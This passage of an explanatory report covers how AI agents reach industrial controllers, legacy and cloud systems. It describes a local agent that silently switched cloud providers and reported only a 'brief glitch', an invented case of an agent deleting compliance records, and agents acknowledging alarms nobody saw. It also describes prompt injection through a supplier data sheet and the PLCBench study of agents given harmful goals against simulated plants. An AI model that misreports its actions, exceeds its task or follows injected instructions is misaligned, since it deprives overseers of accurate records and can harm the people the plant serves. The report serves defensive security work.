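# Securing industrial control, legacy enterprise systems and cloud services that AI agents can reach

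## The three kinds of system and why older ones trust whoever connects

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Companies now connect agents to factory and utility controls, old business systems and cloud platforms, usually through an API or a workflow. An API is an interface that lets one program request data or an action from another. A workflow is a series of automated steps that starts with an event, a ticket or a request. Many of the connected systems are decades older than the agents. Their designers assumed that anyone who could send a command was allowed to, which is much of the reason these systems are hard to secure.

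Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls a physical process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, counts door locks and building ventilation as OT, along with factories, railways and power grids. At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the outgoing water, a controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value), and a pump adds more or less chlorine to match. Anyone who can change the setpoint can therefore change how much chlorine the water contains.

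A legacy system is an older system still in use that was designed before current methods of identity, access control and logging. For example, a wholesaler may keep its stock and purchasing records in an application from the 1990s. The web shop, the warehouse scanners and the supplier portal all connect to it through one service account, which is a login for software rather than for a person. If a mistaken order for 400 pumps appears, the log shows only that account's name.

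Cloud services are computing resources that a company rents and manages over the internet, such as a hosted customer database. Providers built them around APIs from the start, and they normally check the caller's identity and permissions on each request. Their weak point is that those permissions can be too broad. If a key has permission to delete the database, an engineer or agent holding it can do so with a single call.

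Automation has long acted on all of these systems. Most of it follows a playbook, a fixed, reviewed and tested procedure that software runs in the same order every time. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based on whatever it has just read, so nobody can test the exact sequence beforehand. The sequence may also change from one run to the next. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, notes that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

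*Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes agents in industry as still mostly monitoring equipment and notifying staff. In its example, an agent detects that a machine's failures follow the number of cycles it has run rather than the months that have passed, and suggests a new maintenance schedule, which an operator accepts or rejects. Krans and Idzikowski work for a firm that builds control systems, and their account is an impression from the trade, not based on a survey. They add that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without company rules about how the tools may touch critical systems. A company may therefore have more agents in use than it has approved.

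### What a controller does with a command

The device that controls physical equipment is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats the same cycle continuously. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, describes the cycle. The controller first copies all its sensor readings into memory. It then runs its program from top to bottom on those stored readings and stores a result for each output. Finally, it sends the outputs to the pumps, valves or motors, handles network messages, and starts again. One cycle, called a scan, typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds.

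Suppose the waterworks has a setpoint of 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the sensor reads 0.6. The program runs the pump a little faster. Then a message arrives over the network and changes the stored setpoint to 8. On the next scan, the program calculates a much larger gap between target and reading and runs the pump as hard as it can. The calculation is correct, but the program doesn't check whether 8 is a sensible setpoint unless an engineer wrote in an upper limit. In the ten seconds an operator might take to notice, the controller completes between 100 and 10,000 scans.

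Engineers load new control logic from a workstation on the network, so the controller's program can be changed as well as the numbers it works on. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing compiled PLC programs, observes that even small changes to that logic may directly alter the physical process. Some plants back up the controller with an independent safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. NIST associates the best-known type with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a small waterworks may well have none.

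### Where the agent sits

Engineers commonly place equipment on the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0 (the physical process) to 5 (the corporate network). The version below follows CISA's and includes the established or potential uses of AI that the agency lists at each level.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and pumps | Source of data for predictive models |
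| 1 | PLCs and similar local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect local anomalies |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control of one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, an archive of process readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents in business workflows, analysis of plant data |

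Predictive models, which estimate a quantity such as the time to the next breakdown, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. An agent therefore usually runs alongside the email server and the purchasing system, several levels above the plant's machinery.

NIST advises plants to permit connections only between adjacent levels, with firewall rules that stop a Level 4 device from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. In practice, plants have moved away from this separation. *Cyber security of OT networks*, a survey by Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), attributes the change to remote operation, analytics that consume plant data in bulk, and cheap networked sensors that share a network with the controllers. Agents add another reason to open a path between levels. An agent that adjusts a setpoint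 needs some route to the controller, even if it passes through several other machines, whereas one that only reads exported figures needs no controller access.

### Commands that carry no proof of their sender

At the end of that route, the agent's request becomes a message in an industrial protocol such as Modbus, one of the most common. A Modbus write tells the controller to put a given value at a given address in its memory. The message contains no proof of who sent it. According to Vardhan and colleagues, EtherNet/IP and Profinet, two protocols common in factories, also lack built-in authentication and encryption, as does the basic form of DNP3, which electricity and water utilities use. *ICSLure* (2025), which describes a decoy industrial network for studying attackers, concludes that any actor can forge a Modbus message and issue a command to the PLC.

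An older controller treats a device's position on the network as proof of its identity. It accepts any message that reaches it, on the assumption that the firewall and the locked door keep out everything but the engineers' own machines. That assumption was reasonable when the network was a cable inside one building, but it is unsafe once business software has a path to the same cable, because the controller treats a message from an AI agent's gateway exactly as it treats one from the chief engineer. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance on replacing trust by location with a check on each request, most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption.

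The secure variant of the protocol adds checks that the ordinary one lacks. Under the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), both devices present certificates before they exchange anything else, and the client's certificate can name a role such as "Operator". The receiving device can then check whether that role permits the function requested in each message, and return an error if it does not. The specification leaves the rules for each role to the manufacturer or customer. These checks would keep a stranger out of the waterworks, but would not necessarily catch the setpoint of 8, because an operator's role normally includes the right to change setpoints and the standard does not require a limit on chlorine.

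Few plants have got even that far. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to CISA guidance from February 2026 quoted by the news site MeriTalk. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why they don't adopt these versions, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Operators worry that an expired certificate could cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Some protection messages must also arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may be too slow to check a signature in that time. Where newer equipment offers the secure version, CISA finds that it is often switched off to simplify integration or keep compatibility with older devices. Modbus over serial cable, which can run for more than a kilometre,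 has no standard security, according to *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a draft that proposes some.

Attacks in 2026 showed what someone can do simply by connecting to a controller. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory, describes attackers who found PLCs exposed to the internet and connected to them from abroad with the manufacturer's own configuration software. The controllers accepted the connection, and the attackers extracted project files and falsified what operators saw on their screens. A few organisations suffered disruption and financial loss. The advisory also refers owners to a known flaw that lets outsiders bypass authentication on some of the same maker's controllers, so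 missing authentication may not explain every case. The security firm IOActive (2026) noted that the July update also named Siemens and Schneider Electric models.

### Why the old equipment stays

An office computer lasts three to five years. According to NIST, OT components usually last 10 to 15 years, and a whole system can last more than 20. Vardhan and colleagues give 15 to 25 years for controllers, so a PLC that went into service in 2015 could still be dosing chlorine in 2040.

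It may receive few patches in that time. The vendor and then the plant test each software update before it reaches a controller, and the plant has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some processes must be validated again afterwards. The oldest equipment may have no updates available because the vendor has ended support. Adding outside protection can also be difficult, because the device may lack the memory for it, and the plant may lose its service support if it installs another company's security software without the vendor's approval. CISA warns that even an ordinary network scan for weaknesses can knock an old device offline.

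This caution reflects different priorities from those of office computing. Information security programmes usually protect confidentiality first (keeping data from the wrong people), then integrity (keeping it correct), then availability (keeping the system running). In OT, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, and its rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable". Locking an account after a suspicious login annoys a bank customer, but locking out a control room operator during an alarm may cause an accident.

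The order of the middle two, availability and integrity, is not strict. The same NIST guide elsewhere names integrity ahead of availability, and there is a good case for that order with agents. A waterworks with its setpoint at ten times the proper value is still fully available, because every device responds and every connection is up, even though the water is wrong.

### Mistakes, manipulation and attack

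Prompt injection is one way an agent with legitimate access can end up serving someone else. An outsider places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows the instructions in it. Suppose the waterworks has an agent that reads suppliers' documents and updates maintenance settings, and a supplier's data sheet contains a sentence in small print telling any automated reader to raise the chlorine setpoint. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them, so the agent may treat that sentence as part of its job.

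A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. At the wholesaler, a temporary clerk is allowed to view purchase orders but not change them, while the company's agent can change them through its service account. If the clerk asks the agent to cancel an order, the agent sends the request under its own login, and the purchasing system accepts it. Prompt injection often produces a confused deputy, as with the data sheet, but an ordinary request from a colleague, with no hidden text, can do so too. Systems that trust by position are especially exposed because they receive at most the deputy's identity, not the requester's.

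Three situations call for different defences. In the first, an authorised agent makes a mistake, such as dropping a decimal point and writing 8 instead of 0.8. In the second, an outsider manipulates an authorised agent, for example through the data sheet. The company issued the access in both cases and can narrow it, but better resistance to injected text would help only with the second. In the third, an attacker runs their own agent through whatever network access it can get. That agent has no company permissions to narrow, so only a barrier between the network and the equipment defends against it. The Modbus message that reaches the PLC can be identical in all three cases, and the PLC cannot tell them apart.

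There is little public evidence about attackers' AI agents in real plants. An advisory on the website of IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes attackers who used AI-assisted scripting to build tools that can read and write the memory of Siemens controllers. People directed that work, and AI sped up the programming. How an agent uses network access without human direction has to be studied in controlled tests. The results are also relevant to authorised agents, because they connect to the same equipment.

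## How an agent's request reaches a machine

Suppose Ruth, the night operator at the waterworks, asks the company's agent to put the chlorine setpoint back to 0.8. Her request may pass through six stages before the pump changes speed. Each stage checks something different and keeps a different record, and the later records usually don't include her name.

### From the chat window to the controller's memory

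The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to use, and the program around the model carries it out. That program can identify the user from their login and normally keeps the conversation, but the tool call contains much less. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice interface for a machine that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. A spoken request to start the process 20% faster became two tool calls, which gave each variable's name, address, data type and new value or change. Neither call had a field for the speaker's identity. The machine's login details were part of the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could talk to the model could use them.

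The call then goes to a connector, software that turns it into a request another system accepts. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that gives agents a common way to list and call tools. Industrial connectors often check only which program is calling. ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server*, for example, connects AI assistants to WinCC OA, a SCADA system (the supervisory software operators use to watch and control a plant). The owner chooses one secret string, called a token, and pastes it into the settings on both sides. A request with that token looks the same whether it came from Ruth, a trainee or an agent following injected text. The WinCC OA instructions for a server on another machine use plain HTTP, so the token crosses the network unencrypted unless the plant adds its own protection.

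In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present prototype connectors they wrote for ten industrial protocols. They acknowledge that the connectors keep no audit log and that every call runs with the connector's own privileges, regardless of who requested it.

A company can also send the call through a workflow engine, which runs procedures its staff have already written. Red Hat (2026) describes a connector that offers agents the jobs in Ansible, its automation software, under the user's existing permissions. According to Safe Software's *Introducing FME Flow's MCP Server*, an agent's job gets the same permissions and audit trail as any other. Ruth's name will probably stay attached to the request at this stage, because the engine can record that she ran the chlorine job with the value 0.8. Her permissions would still allow a setpoint of 8, although Red Hat says inherited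 permissions ensure the AI "never oversteps".

Next, the engine logs in to the plant's SCADA system, usually under a service account, and from here on the records show only that account. If there is no engine, the connector logs in itself. Conare's *WinCC Unified MCP XT MCP Server*, a directory entry for an open-source connector, lists a service account's name and password among the required settings. An agent can use this connector to change values and to acknowledge and reset alarms. Operators acknowledge an alarm to record that somebody has seen it, so if an agent acknowledges one, it may be marked as seen when no person has noticed it.

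Older controllers often need a protocol converter between them and newer software. The converter may communicate with the newer software through OPC UA, an industrial standard that presents a device's readings, settings and functions as an organised list. OPC UA can identify the caller, though owners may choose not to use this feature. Prosys OPC's *OPC UA Forge*, for example, supports password, certificate and anonymous logins. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) proposes placing an OPC UA server in front of insecure legacy devices so that newer software can reach them over a protected connection. The converter then sends the older controller an ordinary Modbus message, without any information it had about the caller.

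The message finally changes a register, a numbered slot in the PLC's memory that holds a whole number from 0 to 65,535. If the waterworks records chlorine levels in hundredths of a milligram, Ruth's 0.8 is stored as 80. The PLC overwrites the old number and typically keeps no record of who changed it. Xavier and colleagues' Modbus connector rejects values too large for the register, such as 70,000. That check wouldn't catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 80 into 800, because 800 fits in the register.

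If a problem with the water is found in the morning, an investigator may have to match three records by their timestamps: a number that changed in the plant's archive at 02:14, a service account login at about the same time, and a conversation stored in another system. This is fairly easy if there was little other activity that night, but much harder if three operators and two agents share the account.

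The wrong request can also reach a machine when every stage works correctly. Xavier and colleagues made 2,820 tool calls to simulated devices, and in all 210 runs with deliberate faults the connectors returned a clear error. The tests replayed fixed sequences of calls without a language model, so they are evidence that the translation is reliable, but they don't test whether an agent chooses the right call.

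Hofmann and colleagues tested that choice by giving 50 commands to each of five models, which controlled four values on a Siemens PLC. The models carried out 235 of the 250 commands correctly. The most common error was a missing minus sign. For example, GPT-5 increased a motor's speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In three cases a model carried out the same instruction twice. These were 2025 models, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the wrong calls were correctly formatted and used valid credentials, so a connector that checks only format and credentials would let them through.

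### What Zhan and colleagues measured on local devices

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents run on local devices and send each other commands. Their three agents ran on a Mac mini, a small Intel computer and a phone, and controlled lights, switches and other household equipment. The agents communicated through MQTT, a protocol in which every message passes through a central program called a broker. Factories also use MQTT, which is one of the three protocols that Xavier and colleagues tested.

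When the agents behaved properly, all 100 commands that Zhan and colleagues checked carried the sender, the time, the action and an identifier that linked related messages. But when they sent the broker a message with no sender, one with a false sender, a replayed copy of an old command, and a command published directly to a safety-critical channel, it accepted all four. An attacker needs access to the broker first, but can then pose as any of the agents. A request can carry an identity all the way to the device, but that identity is unreliable unless each sender signs its messages and the broker checks the signatures. Zhan and colleagues found no such checks in the agent software they used.

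As an unplanned side effect, the forged messages led the coordinating agent to treat the whole channel as untrustworthy and refuse genuine commands from its operator. A person had to confirm the commands through Telegram, a separate messaging app, before the agent would follow them. An attacker could cause the same lockout just by sending obvious forgeries.

A command took 117 milliseconds on average to go from the agent's message to a confirmed change in the device. No human could react in time, but Zhan and colleagues consider the delay short enough for an automatic monitor to step in, since a door lock takes about half a second to move and a motorised valve one to two seconds. However, their trials only switched lights, and a monitor would also need a way to stop the lock halfway.

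When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent was out of contact for 35.7 seconds, and nobody could monitor it or receive its logs during that time. The backup connection was a USB link meant for software developers, and the researchers expect an ordinary switch to a mobile network to be quicker.

In another test, they sent the phone's agent more sensor data than its model could hold. The agent software switched to a different cloud provider without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The paper describes the first model as local but also describes the agents' model requests as going to cloud providers in normal use. The clearest finding is therefore that the software switched providers unannounced, which matters to a plant with rules about where its data may go.

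These results all come from one household network, and Zhan and colleagues did not test any fixes. The percentages and timings may not carry over to a factory, but the broker would probably behave the same way in any plant that runs MQTT without signatures or restrictions on who may publish to which channel.

### An agent inside the vendor's product

Few requests go through all six stages. An agent that is part of the vendor's own engineering software may never send a command to the plant. For example, Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works alongside TIA Portal, the program engineers use to configure and program Siemens controllers. The agent writes control software, sets up devices and builds whole projects from a plain-language description of a machine. Siemens reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it.

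According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the agent checks its work against the project's requirements and revises it before an engineer reviews it. This review is the main safeguard on this route, and its value depends on how carefully the engineer reads several hundred lines of working code late in a project. A mistake can stay in the controller's program for months until conditions at the plant trigger it. By then the records will probably show which engineer loaded the program, but not necessarily which parts the agent wrote.

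### A connector to plant data or controllers

Connectors to a plant's archive mostly read data from it. AVEVA's *Enhancing Maintenance with PI MCP Server and Generative AI* describes one that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built to help agents monitor its gas turbines around the world. Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* lists an open-source connector that gives agents read-only tools for the same archive software. An agent with a read-only connector can misread the data and give bad advice, but it can't use the connector to change a setpoint.

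Connectors to live systems can often change them as well as read from them. ETM's sample requests include setting pump P-101 to 50%, and its documentation warns that changes directly affect the connected process. The default settings are read-only, but the WinCC OA documentation is inconsistent about how to keep them that way. It tells owners to exclude the tool that manages OPC UA connections, then includes that tool in its example of a read-only setup.

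Prosys OPC's *Mastering Forge* describes a connector that can write values and call OPC UA methods, which are functions a device offers to other software. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) presents a prototype in which each machine skill is a method an agent can call. A single call can start a long sequence of movements, so it may do more than changing a setpoint would. It can also be safer, because the machine's engineers wrote the sequence and the agent only decides when to start it.

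Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, for the SCADA product Ignition, comes with no tools. Plant engineers write their own, so an agent can change only what their scripts allow. Adsify's *MCP Server*, a connector to PLCs, stays off until the owner enables it and requires a separate permission for writes.

The strictest example is pacsys' *MCP Server*, for the particle accelerator control system ACNET. It refuses every write until the owner supplies a policy, which can limit the devices an agent may change, the range of values it may set and how fast it may change them. It also requires a login through Kerberos, a network identity system. If the login is the operator's own, it carries their identity further towards the machine than a shared token would.

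| Connector | What it reaches | Can an agent write? | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | Ten industrial protocols | Yes, unless a setting turns writes off | None for individual users |
| ETM professional control | WinCC OA | Yes, if the owner adds write tools | One shared token |
| Conare (directory entry) | WinCC Unified | Yes, including alarms | Service account |
| Prosys OPC | OPC UA servers that the owner has indexed | Yes, and it can call methods | API key |
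| Inductive Automation | Ignition | Depends on the owner's scripts | API token |
| Adsify | PLCs | Yes, with a separate permission | Signed token in production |
| pacsys | ACNET | Only under a policy | Kerberos login for writes |

These range from research prototypes to commercial products, and plants don't necessarily use every documented feature. But the large suppliers are moving the same way. Siemens' *SIMATIC WinCC V8.2* lists an MCP server among the new features of another of its SCADA products, and IT News Africa's *AVEVA Announces New Capabilities to Embed AI across Industrial Organizations* (2026) reports that AVEVA will add MCP to its cloud and on-site systems. According to Software Toolbox's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the data-routing product OPC Router can already act as an MCP server for any data source connected to it. A plant may therefore get an agent connector in a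 routine upgrade without seeking one.

### An AI tool in the engineer's own session

An engineer can also install an AI tool on a work laptop that already has access to the plant. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that such a tool works inside the engineer's logged-in session and can use whatever the engineer can. It needs no account of its own, and this can happen even if the plant has no project to introduce AI. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026), which has nearly the same text, calls this "shadow AI access". Cyolo sells access controls, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

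The article gives two invented examples and no real incidents. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make a slow laptop faster, and the agent deletes large, apparently unused files. Some of them, stored on a shared plant drive, are production records that the company has to keep for compliance reviews. The deletion succeeds because the engineer has the right to delete files on that drive.

TiaCommander, a third-party connector for TIA Portal, runs on the engineer's computer and gives an AI assistant 230 actions, including writing control logic and loading it into the PLC. The connector checks that a program compiles before loading it, which catches broken code but not a badly chosen setpoint. It also requires a fixed sentence acknowledging that the PLC will change, but the model can supply that sentence in the tool call without asking anyone. Whether the engineer sees a request for approval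 depends on the AI application. The connector can also store encrypted PLC passwords, so the assistant can connect to read live values without the engineer typing a password.

Krans and Idzikowski regard agents that rewrite a plant's control logic without human involvement as a long-term prospect. Software that would let an agent attempt this is already free to download, but few plants would trust an agent to do it yet.

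It is hard to tell how common such tools are. Inductive Automation surveyed people who had downloaded its experimental AI module for Ignition. About 75% were controls or automation engineers, about 80% wanted agents to help develop projects, and about 75% used the desktop version of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. We can infer little about engineers in general from the survey, because these people had chosen to try an AI module. It does suggest that engineers who experiment tend to connect a general-purpose assistant to their plant software.

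When an agent uses a shared token, the log omits the person behind the request. When it works through a tool in the engineer's session, the log includes the engineer's name but no sign that software chose the action. Blocking every agent account would not help in the second case, because this agent has no account of its own.

### An order that other software carries out

An agent can also affect a machine without connecting to any plant equipment. In a paint factory, for example, the business system might hold production orders, each with a product code and a quantity. Before every shift, a separate program collects the orders, looks up the recipe for each code, and sends the mixing times and temperatures to the PLCs. If an agent in the planning office mistakenly changes a code from 4107 to 4170 while correcting orders, the program will send the PLCs the wrong recipe the next morning, and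 the mixer will heat the batch to the wrong temperature.

Closing a work order can have the same effect. If the maintenance system returns a pump to automatic operation when its work order is closed, an agent that closes old work orders could start the pump.

The paint factory may well have a rule that agents must not touch OT, and a firewall to enforce it. The agent obeyed the rule, because it only edited a record it had permission to edit in an office system and never opened a connection to the plant. The design also satisfies NIST's advice to allow connections only between adjacent levels, because each program passed the order only to its neighbour. The PLC received its settings from the same program that has sent them every morning for years. The rule failed because it controls only connections, and the agent affected the plant through data sent over connections that were already allowed.

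The delay gives someone a chance to notice the wrong code overnight and correct it, which would be impossible if the agent had written directly to the PLC. If nobody does, the delay can make the error harder to trace. An engineer investigating the bad batch will start with the mixer and the program that feeds it, and has little reason to suspect an edit made the previous afternoon in the planning office.

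There is little public evidence of agents doing this in real factories. PhysicalMCP's *MCP Servers for Industrial Manufacturing* (2026), an unsigned guide, describes creating work orders through MCP as still unsolved at production quality. But an agent can edit an order without a special industrial connector, by using the business system's ordinary API or a workflow that the company has published as a tool. Safe Software advertises that such workflows can give agents access to any system its product can read or write, including legacy and on-site ones.

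The closest documented case is Hofmann and colleagues' coating machine. Their model starts the robot by writing "Apply Coating" into a text variable. When the PLC reads this text, it sends a job number to the robot's controller, which carries out the movement. The route was not fully indirect, because the model connected to the PLC. But a rule against changing speeds or temperatures would still have allowed the command, because the model wrote a piece of text that other equipment turned into motion.

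To close this route, a company would have to treat the product code on a production order as a control on the mixer. It would first have to find out which fields in its office systems become settings on a machine.

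## Industrial control: when a command has a physical effect

If an agent enters 400 pumps in the wholesaler's stock list instead of 40, a clerk can correct the number, and the mistake does no harm unless someone acts on it first. A control action is a request that changes the state of a physical process or of a device that governs one. A wrong control action begins to have an effect as soon as the controller carries it out, and correcting it later does not undo what the pumps and heaters have already done. In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean physical safety, because OT systems control equipment that can harm people.

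### Delays, permanent effects and probes

Suppose the waterworks sends out 2,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and its agent writes a chlorine setpoint of 8 instead of 0.8. If Ruth notices after 15 minutes and restores the old value, up to 500 cubic metres of overdosed water may already be in the mains. She can flush the pipes and warn customers, but she can't get the water back. Other commands can also do permanent damage, such as cracking a pipe with a sudden rise in pressure or ruining a batch of paint by overheating it.

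Delay also makes it harder for an agent to check its own work. An agent that updates a stock record can read the record back and know that the change worked, but reading a setpoint back from a PLC proves only that the controller stored the number. If the chlorine sensor is some way downstream, it may take ten minutes to register the new dose. An agent that checks the sensor after one minute, sees no change and raises the setpoint again will have overshot by the time the first change appears.

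A delay can also make a command unsafe. Opening an inlet valve may be sensible when a tank is half full but cause a flood if the command runs twenty minutes later. Reversing a mistaken command may be unsafe too. If an agent stops a pump by accident and a technician opens the casing to find out why, restarting the pump could injure the technician.

Agents also bring from office computing the habit of probing unfamiliar systems with test requests. On a business system, the worst result is usually an error message, but CISA warns that on a plant network even an ordinary scan can knock an old device offline. Many older controllers have little spare processing power, so a burst of unexpected messages can interfere with the control program. An authorised agent with a wrong address in its settings might cause such interference by trying several ways to get an answer.

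### PLCBench: from network access to a physical effect

A PLC can accept a new value without any effect on the plant, because the process may not use that value or the control program may overwrite it on the next scan. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) therefore tested whether AI agents could turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect. It used real PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulator sent sensor readings to the PLC, the PLC's program returned commands for the pumps and heaters, and the simulator calculated the resulting levels and temperatures.

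Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited set of process readings, but not the protocol, the control program or a list of what each memory address did. It had programming tools, public software libraries, up to 100 actions and one hour. The test began after the break-in, so it didn't cover how an attacker would get into the network.

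The five models tested were OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each made three attempts at all 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. Beforehand, the researchers ran each combination for an hour without an agent to confirm that it stayed stable, then used their own script to confirm that the harmful goal was reachable. They scored each run from network recordings and the simulator's data, and ignored the agent's own account of the result. A run succeeded if the harmful condition lasted for 30 continuous seconds.

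| Stage the agent reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents produced a sustained physical effect in 75 runs, or 31.3%. In 98 of the failed runs, the agent stopped before it had read any valid data. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but did not sustain the harmful condition. In the other five, it read valid data but did not change a relevant value. The agents succeeded in about 55% of the 137 runs in which they changed a relevant value.

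In 141 of the 142 runs in which an agent could read from the controller, it also changed a value. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, but an agent would have much the same opportunity with a controller that lacks authentication.

The early failures depended heavily on the controller. Agents read data from the Siemens PLC in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58, but from the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi in only 12 runs each. Each protocol appeared on just one controller, so the test can't separate the difficulty of the protocol from that of the device. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol, agents made a relevant write in all 60 runs and achieved a sustained effect in 30. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar interface slows an agent down but should not count as a security barrier.

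Success rates also differed widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once in each of the 16 combinations, but in all three attempts in only nine of them. The other models succeeded in between 5 and 15 runs each. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it made a relevant write, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97, or 38%. The overall figure of 55% is therefore a poor guide to any one model. A model's refusal to take part counted as a failure, so refusals may partly explain a low score. Developers have since released stronger models, and today's rates would probably be higher.

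What happened after a relevant write depended on the process, and on where its built-in protection began.

| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Protection in the control program | Successes after a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Forced recovery at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heating | Temperature above 130°C | Forced cooling above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Mixing and evaporation | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | High-level recovery leaves the heater setting alone | 19 of 34 |
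| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | Lockout only if an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

In each case the protection guarded against an extreme reading, but harm began below that limit or came from a combination of readings that no single limit covered. The four-tank process was the hardest to attack because the tanks affect one another, so an agent had to raise one level while holding another steady. The researchers set the protective limits in their own programs, and a real plant's limits may be better or worse.

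Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a fuller view of the process, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. They compared 90 runs with this extra information against 90 matching runs without it, using the Siemens and Schneider controllers and every process except the single tank. Success after a relevant write rose from 38 of 86 runs (44.2%) to 57 of 89 (64.0%). The agents found and read from the controllers in all 90 runs of both sets. The extra information helped the agents see the effects of their changes, which many had been unable to work out from the basic readings.

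PLCBench used simulated plants, each with one controller and no operators. In a real control room, an operator might have noticed a tank at 86% and stepped in. The rules also limited how fast the agents could send requests and barred them from managing the controller itself, for example by replacing its program. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often an agent would crash a PLC by accident or damage equipment.

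### How far the results apply to an authorised agent

An attacker's agent has to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values matter. A company does this work for its own agent when it installs a connector. An authorised agent therefore largely avoids the difficulty that ended 98 of the PLCBench runs, much as the agents that used the software controller did.

If an outsider manipulates the company's agent through injected text, the agent may have a harmful goal as well as a working connection and detailed readings from the plant's archive. The closest PLCBench figure for this case is the 64% from the runs with richer feedback, rather than the overall 31.3%. The 64% is not a forecast, though, because Zhou and colleagues gave their agents the harmful goal directly. They did not test whether text hidden in a data sheet could make an agent adopt such a goal and pursue it over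 dozens of actions.

PLCBench is a much weaker guide to honest mistakes. Its agents were trying to cause harm, and they adjusted each step after seeing the result of the last. An agent that drops a decimal point isn't looking for a dangerous value, and most wrong values are probably not dangerous. The PLCBench percentages therefore don't measure the chance that an authorised agent's mistake will cause damage.

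A single mistake can still have a lasting effect. If an agent changes a pump's speed directly, the control program may overwrite the change within a second, but if the agent enters a wrong setpoint, the program will drive the process to that value and hold it there. The mistake may also get through the same gaps in protection that the attacks exploited. Protection that starts at 90% will not respond to a tank filled to 87%, whether an agent did it by accident or an attacker did it on purpose.

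The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested on a PLC got 6% of their commands wrong, which gives some idea of how often authorised agents err. If an agent makes ten changes a night, each with an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong change that night is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. If we assume a current model has a wrong-command rate of only 0.5%, the nightly chance drops to about 5%, but the agent would still make around 18 wrong changes a year. Real errors are also not fully independent, because they tend to cluster around particular kinds of request. The harm depends on how many of the wrong changes are dangerous and how many the plant or its operators catch in time.

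A better test for this purpose would give the agent an ordinary job, such as keeping a tank level steady while operators switch pumps, and count how often the process leaves its safe range. It would also need to include late readings, faulty sensors and ambiguous requests, since a well-meaning agent is most likely to make mistakes under these conditions.

The finding on richer feedback creates a difficulty for plants that want agents to adjust equipment. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include write permission. But an authorised agent without good readings can't tell that its last change was a mistake. A plant can avoid the problem by having the agent only give advice, which it can do with all the data and no write access. An agent that makes changes itself needs the same combination of information and control that made the attacks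 more successful.

### Tests that started further from the controller

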